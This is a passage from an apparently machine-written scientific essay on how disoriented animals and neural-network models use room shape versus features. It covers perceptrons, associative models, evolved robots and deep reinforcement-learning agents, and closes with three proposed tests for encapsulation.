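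Nora Newcombe and Janellen Huttenlocher proposed adaptive combination, the view closest to the statistical weighting of sight and touch. On this view, an animal weights each cue according to its salience, its reliability and how easy it is to encode, and experience can change these weights. Sutton and Newcombe explain that this accounts naturally for the effects of room size and past experience. They also point out that several animals without language combine shape and features, which counts against the proposal that human adults need language to do so.

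The difficulty is determining the weights. Ernst and Banks predicted them from separate measurements of each sense. If researchers infer a blue wall's weight only from the searches that the weight is supposed to explain, the theory can fit almost any result, even one that implies a weight close to zero.

### Telling encapsulation from a learned preference

The competing explanations predict different results when experimenters change the task, the need for the cue or the subject's history.

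| Explanation | Same memory of the feature guides another task | Feature guides reorientation when shape gives no help | Different experience changes reorientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | No | Only if the subject now notices it | Yes |
| Low salience | Yes | Yes, at least weakly | Yes |
| Learned disregard | Yes | Not until the subject relearns its value | Yes |
| Encapsulation | Yes | No | No |

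The evidence on the first test is good. Toddlers remembered the coloured box after being spun, and the mice used the markings to recognise their chamber on the same trials in which they did not use them to work out direction. Both results make it unlikely that the toddlers and mice simply failed to pay attention to the cues.

The results on the second test conflict. Biegler and Morris's rats failed in a square arena where a white curtain was the only guide. But Nardini (2008) found that children of 18 to 24 months, the same age as Hermer and Spelke's, reoriented by wall colour once the bias towards geometry had been removed. A strong incentive can matter too. Cheng and Newcombe describe an experiment in which rats made systematic rotational errors when they searched a dry rectangular arena for food, but not when the same arena was a swimming pool they had to escape.

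The effects of learning history are the hardest test for the claim that the whole animal's reorientation is encapsulated. The mice changed within a day or two. Hermer and Spelke themselves discuss recordings by Knierim and colleagues from rat brain cells that respond to place or direction. In many rats that had been disoriented before every encounter with a landmark, these cells did not follow it, even though it never moved. In rats that had first learned the landmark while oriented, the cells followed it even after disorientation. A rat that is disoriented whenever it meets a landmark has little chance to learn that the landmark stays put, so its failure to use the landmark may come from its training.

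A defender of encapsulation can still say that the animal learned to use features while one process inside it had no access to them. Behaviour can't settle this because it reflects every process at once, but neural recordings can help. Gagliardi and colleagues found that most of the hippocampal cells they recorded in mice stayed aligned with the chamber's geometry on all three days, even after the mice had begun to use the markings for direction. But the firing rates of the active cells came to reflect both the geometry and the markings, and these changes accompanied more efficient recovery of direction. Gagliardi and colleagues therefore accept that geometry guides reorientation but reject the claim that the underlying map is modular.

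## Whether trained networks are encapsulated in the same way

Gagliardi and colleagues could record from only some of a mouse's brain cells, but the builder of a computer model can inspect the whole model. If a model without a geometric module makes the same errors as a disoriented rat, the rat's errors alone are not evidence that it has such a module.

### A perceptron in a rectangular room

In 2010 Michael Dawson and colleagues applied a perceptron, a network whose inputs connect directly to its output, to the reorientation task. *The Cognitive Science of Reorientation* (Dupuis, 2012) presents a later version, the operant perceptron, which learns only from the places it visits.

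The operant perceptron receives one location at a time, as a list of 17 ones and zeros. Two of these inputs stand for the angle between the walls (90° in a corner, 180° partway along a wall). Nine stand for the colour of the object at the location, and six for combinations of wall lengths, such as a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and outputs

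P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P estimates the probability that a location holds a reward. Gradient descent moves P towards 1 for the rewarded location and towards 0 for the others. P is also the probability that the network visits the location, and the weights change only after a visit.

In one simulation, each corner had an object of a different colour and one corner held the reward. After several thousand passes through the corners, the rewarded object had a large positive weight, and the object in the diagonally opposite corner had a large negative one. For a corner with the correct wall lengths but no familiar object, z was about 0 and P about 0.5. This estimate is sensible because half of the corners with those wall lengths held the reward.

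When the experimenters made all the objects white, the network therefore favoured both corners with the correct shape. When they moved each object to the next corner, the network chose the corner with the rewarded object more often than any other single corner, but chose the two corners with the correct shape more often in total. Dupuis describes a similar pattern in animals.

However, the trained perceptron makes rotational errors only after features have been removed or moved. Cheng's rats and Hermer and Spelke's toddlers made them with every feature in place. So the perceptron reproduces the finding that animals learn about shape even when a feature would be enough, but not the finding that suggested encapsulation.

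A small change would produce the second finding too. Suppose that each object's input has a strength of s instead of 1 and that all the weights start at zero. Every corner then has an output of 0.5, so the error is +0.5 at the rewarded corner and −0.5 at the other three. One pass through the corners changes z by these amounts, multiplied by the learning rate:

| Corner | Change in z | If s = 1 | If s = 0.1 |
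|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | −1 + 0.5s² | −0.5 | −0.995 |
| Diagonally opposite | −1 − 0.5s² | −1.5 | −1.005 |
| Each of the other two | −2 − 0.5s² | −2.5 | −2.005 |

When the objects are faint, the network at first responds almost identically to the two ends of the correct diagonal. With more training it learns to tell them apart, much as the mice learned to use the wall markings for direction by their second day. The objects are directly connected to the output throughout, so low salience causes these errors rather than encapsulation.

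### The dispute with Miller and Shettleworth

Shape and features also share one error in the model that Miller and Shettleworth proposed in 2007:

P_L = V_L / ΣV

ΔV = α × (λ − V_L) × P_L

V_L is the total strength of the cues at location L, ΣV is the sum of these totals over all locations, and P_L is the probability of searching at L. The symbols α and λ mean the same as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

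Dawson and colleagues pointed out that P_L is not always a probability. If the totals at four corners are 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, they add up to 0.2, and the first corner gets a "probability" of 2.5. This makes the next learning step at that corner 2.5 times as large as it would be under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Miller and Shettleworth responded by counting negative totals as zero, but Dupuis showed that the model could still behave erratically when learning was fast.

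In their 2013 reply, *Associative Models of Instrumental Learning*, Miller and Shettleworth accept the criticism and remove P_L from the learning step. Their corrected simulation chooses one location at random, weighted by the probabilities, and updates only the cues there.

They also criticise the perceptron because its outputs for different corners need not add up to 1, so they can't be read directly as choice probabilities. In one of their simulations, the output for the correctly shaped corners was 0.81 whether or not an attractive feature stood in a wrong corner. Animals, however, go to the correct corners less often when a feature draws them elsewhere. When each output is divided by the sum of all four, the predicted share of correct choices falls from 96% without the feature to 87% with it.

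The correction matters for an experiment by Horne and Pearce. Their rats learned that an escape platform lay in corners of a certain shape, and then that a particular feature in those corners meant there was no platform. Later the feature and the platform appeared together in those corners. On the Rescorla–Wagner account, the feature's negative strength lowered the total prediction, so the error was larger and the rats could learn more about shape. As the account predicts, in a test without features these rats searched the correctly shaped corners more than rats trained with a new feature.

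Dupuis and Dawson claimed that the perceptron predicts this result and the Miller–Shettleworth model doesn't. When Miller and Shettleworth rebuilt the perceptron, its output for the correct corners was higher for the first group, at 0.998 against 0.985, but so was its output for the wrong corners, at 0.090 against 0.068. Converting these outputs into choices gives 92% correct for the first group and 94% for the second, the reverse of the observed order. The Miller–Shettleworth model also predicts the wrong order.

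Both models predict that the first group learns more about shape, so the rats' behaviour supports the shared error signal. The models fail at the step that converts what the rats learned into choices. As LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* explains, Rescorla and Wagner deliberately left that step unspecified.

In the corrected Miller–Shettleworth model, blocking also depends on how long training lasts. The model predicts that after moderate training, once the feature is removed, rats that already knew the feature will choose correctly shaped corners 87% of the time and control rats 89%. This small difference fits an experiment that found no blocking. With longer training, the feature gains most of the associative strength in both groups, and their accuracy without it falls towards chance. Miller and Shettleworth report that a later experiment confirmed a similar prediction.

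Neither model could learn the mice's task from one cue for each chamber and one for each corner shape. Both models only add up cue strengths, and the task is an exclusive-or problem because the rewarded corner shape differed between the chambers.

### Agents that evolved

Ponticorvo and Miglino (2010), in *Encoding geometric and non-geometric information*, studied how experience affects the choice between shape and features. They used simulated evolution to produce their agents, rather than training them by gradient descent. A program tests many networks with different weights, keeps the best performers, and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next generation, without using an error signal to adjust individual weights.

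The agents mostly encountered one kind of cue, either geometric or non-geometric. They oriented well when only one kind was present, but when both were present, they favoured the kind they had encountered more often. A single undivided network processed both kinds of cue.

Blocking can't explain this preference as it does for the perceptron, because the weights don't learn from a shared error. Selection could have a similar effect, though, since a network loses little by handling a rare cue badly. The method also shows why innateness and modularity are separate questions. If evolution sets an agent's weights, the agent can start life with a preference for geometry and still have no geometric module. Likewise, a newly hatched chick that relies on shape need not have one.

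LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* describes simpler evolved agents, small wheeled robots that Lund and Miglino built in 1998. Each robot had eight sensors that detected nearby obstacles and controlled two motors. After 30 generations, the robots reached the goal corner of a plain rectangular arena on 41% of trials and the opposite corner on another 41%.

The robots did this without measuring or storing the shape of the arena. Away from the walls, they curved gently to the left, which brought them to a long wall from all eight starting points. They then turned left and followed the wall to a corner, which was always either the goal or the corner opposite it. The method failed in arenas of even slightly different sizes, but Nolfi later evolved robots that coped with several sizes.

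These robots had no sensor for colour or pattern, so they had no such features to ignore. They show that shape can guide a search without an internal map, but not why an animal would ignore a coloured wall.

### Errors from views

The model in Sheynikhovich and colleagues' *Is there a geometric module for spatial orientation?* (2009) receives the visual features of a rat's local views and can navigate in two ways. One strategy links views directly to movements. The other computes the rat's position with simulated grid cells and place cells, which are modelled on brain cells that respond to location.

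Both strategies produced errors along the correct diagonal, but in different patterns. The paper reports that these patterns are consistent with animal data. If the strategy affects the pattern, two experiments in the same room could give different results because the rats navigated differently. The paper argues that this explanation is simpler and more biologically plausible than a geometric module.

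Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another when both fit the evidence. But every theory in this field sets out to explain diagonal errors, so experiments designed to separate the theories, such as Lee and Spelke's with the low frame of rods, are a harder test than accounting for those errors. *A modular geometric mechanism for reorientation in children* reports seven experiments meant to distinguish between image matching, adaptive combination and a module. They varied the size, motion and dimensionality of objects in a cylindrical space, and the objects' distance from its border.

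### What the models were given

A geometric module would have to do at least two things: pick out the shape of the room from everything the animal senses, and keep other information out of the calculation of direction. Some of these models do not do the first.

| Model | Input | How much of the first job the input does |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Wall lengths on the left and right, angle, object | Almost all |
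| Miller–Shettleworth | One cue for each kind of corner, plus features and context | All |
| Lund and Miglino's robots | Distance to nearby obstacles | Little, but the sensors exclude colour and pattern |
| Sheynikhovich and colleagues | Visual features of local views | Little |

A defender of the module could say that the perceptron's wall-length inputs are the module's output, so the perceptron models only what happens after the module. The perceptron does show that this later stage can weigh shape and features together, which is difficult to reconcile with a module that controls behaviour on its own, but it doesn't show how an animal obtains the wall lengths. The view-based model avoids this objection, so it is stronger evidence that diagonal errors don't require a module.

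None of the models shows that animals lack a module, because very different mechanisms can produce the same searches. For the same reason, a model built from separate modules would not show that animals have one. Dollé, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2018) built such a model of rodent navigation in *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking*. One module links nearby cues to directions of movement, another plans routes on a map, and a third explores at random. A gate learns from reward which module to follow, and only one module controls movement at a time.

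The module for nearby cues has no access to the planner's map, but the whole model still changes its behaviour with experience and reproduces blocking, which Dollé and colleagues say no single module can explain. They simulated cues in water mazes, not competition between shape and features in a rectangle. Even so, their simulations weaken the argument that blocking rules out separate systems, because competition can take place at the gate that selects between modules.

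### Three tests for encapsulation

Researchers can check directly whether a cue could affect a trained network's output, which they cannot do with an animal. The network does not use the cue if, at its current weights, changing the cue while keeping the rest of the input fixed does not change the output. It is encapsulated from the cue only if the same would be true at all weights that learning could reach.

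This suggests testing whether there is a path from the cue to the output, whether retraining leads the network to use the cue, and whether the network's use of the cue depends on its training history.

A network can have a path from a cue to its output and still be unable to learn to use the cue. Suppose the cue passes through two weights in sequence, u and v, so that its effect on the output is proportional to u × v. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. If both are exactly zero, neither changes, however useful the cue would be. Random starting weights make this unlikely, but pruning, which deletes weak connections, can cause it.

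In most networks that leave a cue unused, the cue can still come to affect the output. Kirichenko and colleagues' retrained readouts and Gerigk and colleagues' robots both came to rely on a cue that another cue had outweighed. Retraining fails more often when part of the network stays fixed. It failed in the stacked-picture task when the frozen layers had lost most of the information about the photograph. Including a few mismatched pictures in the original training data prevented that loss, so the failure also depended on how the network was first trained.

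### Learning about a landmark by using it

In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) varied the training history of agents that navigate a maze. Each agent started at a random position, facing a random direction, and had to find a hidden goal. It received the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight. The walls were white except for a pink one that blocked a shortcut. In each episode, the pink wall was missing with probability p.

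Agents trained with p = 0.1 therefore met the pink wall in 90% of episodes and could rarely gain anything from noticing that it was gone. By the end of training, these agents took an open shortcut about half the time, while agents trained with p of 0.3 or more took it almost every time.

Liu and Borisyuk measured how much the pink wall's presence changed the response of each unit in the network's memory layer. Early in training, this sensitivity fell in most agents, but less in those that encountered the wall often. Later, it became higher in the agents that had learned to use the shortcut than in those that encountered the wall often. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark strengthens its encoding more than frequent exposure does.

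If that is right, counting how often an agent meets a cue is the wrong way to measure its experience with that cue. Ponticorvo and Miglino's agents favoured the cue they had met more often, but that cue had presumably also led them to the goal more often. In the maze, how often an agent met a cue did not match how often the cue led it to the goal.

However, Liu and Borisyuk calculated sensitivity from the agents' own runs, and an agent that uses the shortcut follows different routes when the wall is present and when it is absent. Liu and Borisyuk also found that the network encodes the agent's planned route. A unit that responded to the route and not to the wall could therefore score as sensitive to the landmark, but only in agents that used the shortcut. Opening the shortcut also changes the distances the agent receives, so the measure doesn't isolate the colour pink.

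The behaviour is easier to interpret. All the agents had the same architecture, and those that were slow to take the shortcut used it more as training went on. By all three tests, their underuse is a learned preference. However, the maze's inner walls make it asymmetrical, so an agent can work out its direction from distances alone, and the maze therefore doesn't test reorientation by colour.

### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

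Animals and networks usually differ in both their experience and how they learn, so it is hard to say which explains a difference in behaviour. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) matched the experience of chicks and artificial agents. They used data from chicks that had hatched in darkness and lived for a week in chambers where a screen showed one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. They then trained the agents in virtual copies of those chambers.

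In the first test, the chicks and agents chose between the familiar object and a blank screen. Every chick preferred the object, but only 37% of the agents did. The second test showed the familiar object from many angles beside an unfamiliar object seen from the angle used in rearing. Across these new views, 87% of the chicks recognised the familiar object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which usually matched the original picture more closely pixel by pixel.

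Experience alone therefore doesn't determine which cues a learner relies on. The chicks also behaved much more alike than the agents did, which suggests that something in the chicks constrains what they learn. That constraint could be a built-in preference, a better visual system or a different motive. The agents were rewarded for novelty, for instance, while imprinting makes a chick seek out the familiar. None of these possibilities requires the chick's recognition process to be closed to other information.

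The agents may also have failed because they didn't use the object's identity to decide where to go, even though they had encoded it. Pak and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar visual networks learned features that stay the same across views in these chambers. Time spent near a screen can't distinguish a failure to encode the identity from a failure to use it, but a probe on the agents' activations could test whether they encoded it.

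After training, Pak and colleagues froze the agents' weights to imitate the end of the period in which chicks can imprint. A frozen agent can't learn to use a neglected cue during the test, even if the network's structure would let the cue affect the output. Resistance to new experience is therefore evidence of encapsulation only if the learner can still learn other things of the same kind.

### Frozen components and separate encoders

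The closest parallels to encapsulation arise when designers restrict what one part of a network can receive or learn. Suppose a frozen vision encoder discards the colour of the walls and a navigation network receives only the encoder's output. Training the navigation network can't restore the colour. If no other part of the system holds the colour, the system doesn't encode it at all. The navigation network is encapsulated in Fodor's sense if a second encoder keeps the colour and the system uses it for something else, such as describing the room.

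Pak and colleagues' agents had this kind of structure. The network that chose movements and the module that calculated the novelty reward had separate visual layers. Whatever the reward module learned about the object could reach the movement network only through the size of the reward. The separation was incomplete because both parts received the same pictures, and the movement network could have learned the same features itself.

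Vision-language models contain a clearer case of encapsulation. The system uses the question to produce its answer, but in the usual design the vision encoder never receives the question. Retraining the existing weights would not let the question influence the encoder, because that would require a new connection. This resembles Fodor's account of speech perception.

Preventing the question from affecting how the encoder processes a picture doesn't explain why a model reports two legs on a three-legged ostrich, because information about the extra leg can still influence the answer. A network can therefore contain an encapsulated component and leave a cue unused for an unrelated reason.

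| Test | Ordinary network, all weights trainable | Network that depends on a frozen component | Component with no connection from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a path from the cue? | Yes | Only if the frozen component passes the cue on | No |
| Does retraining bring the cue into use? | Usually | Only if there is a path | No |
| Does use depend on training history? | Yes, along with architecture and starting weights | Yes, including training before the freeze | No |

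By these tests, a network that has only learned to rely on another cue is not encapsulated. Its behaviour fits learned disregard or low salience, two of the rival explanations for how disoriented animals behave. Strict encapsulation comes from the wiring, and designers usually build it in deliberately.

### The missing experiment

A single search of preprints found no deep network tested on the disorientation task itself, though such a study may exist. The comparison between networks and disoriented animals currently relies on small models and related tasks.

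Researchers could run the experiment with existing methods by placing agents, each with a camera and a memory, in a virtual copy of Lee and colleagues' rectangle with one striped wall. On each trial, an agent would find a goal in a new corner, lose track of its direction, and search for the goal again. For half of the agents, the striped wall would stay in place throughout training. For the other half, it would move at random between the first visit and the search, so that it gave no information about direction.

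The second group should learn to rely on shape and make rotational errors, even in tests where the stripes don't move. Researchers could then use a probe to check whether these agents still encode the stripes' position, and an interchange to test whether that encoding affects which corner they choose. They could also train the agents on a second task that requires the stripes, such as going to the striped wall on command. An agent that used the stripes for this task but ignored them after disorientation would match the toddlers who remembered the coloured box but did not use it to reorient.

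The researchers could next keep the stripes in place and continue training. A learned preference should give way, and they could compare the number of trials this took with the one or two days it took the mice. As a control, they could build an agent that is encapsulated by design, in which the part that restores direction receives only the distances to the walls, while another part receives the full picture. If this agent could still learn to reach the correct corner by approaching the stripes directly, the experiment would also show how much flexible behaviour can conceal an encapsulated process.
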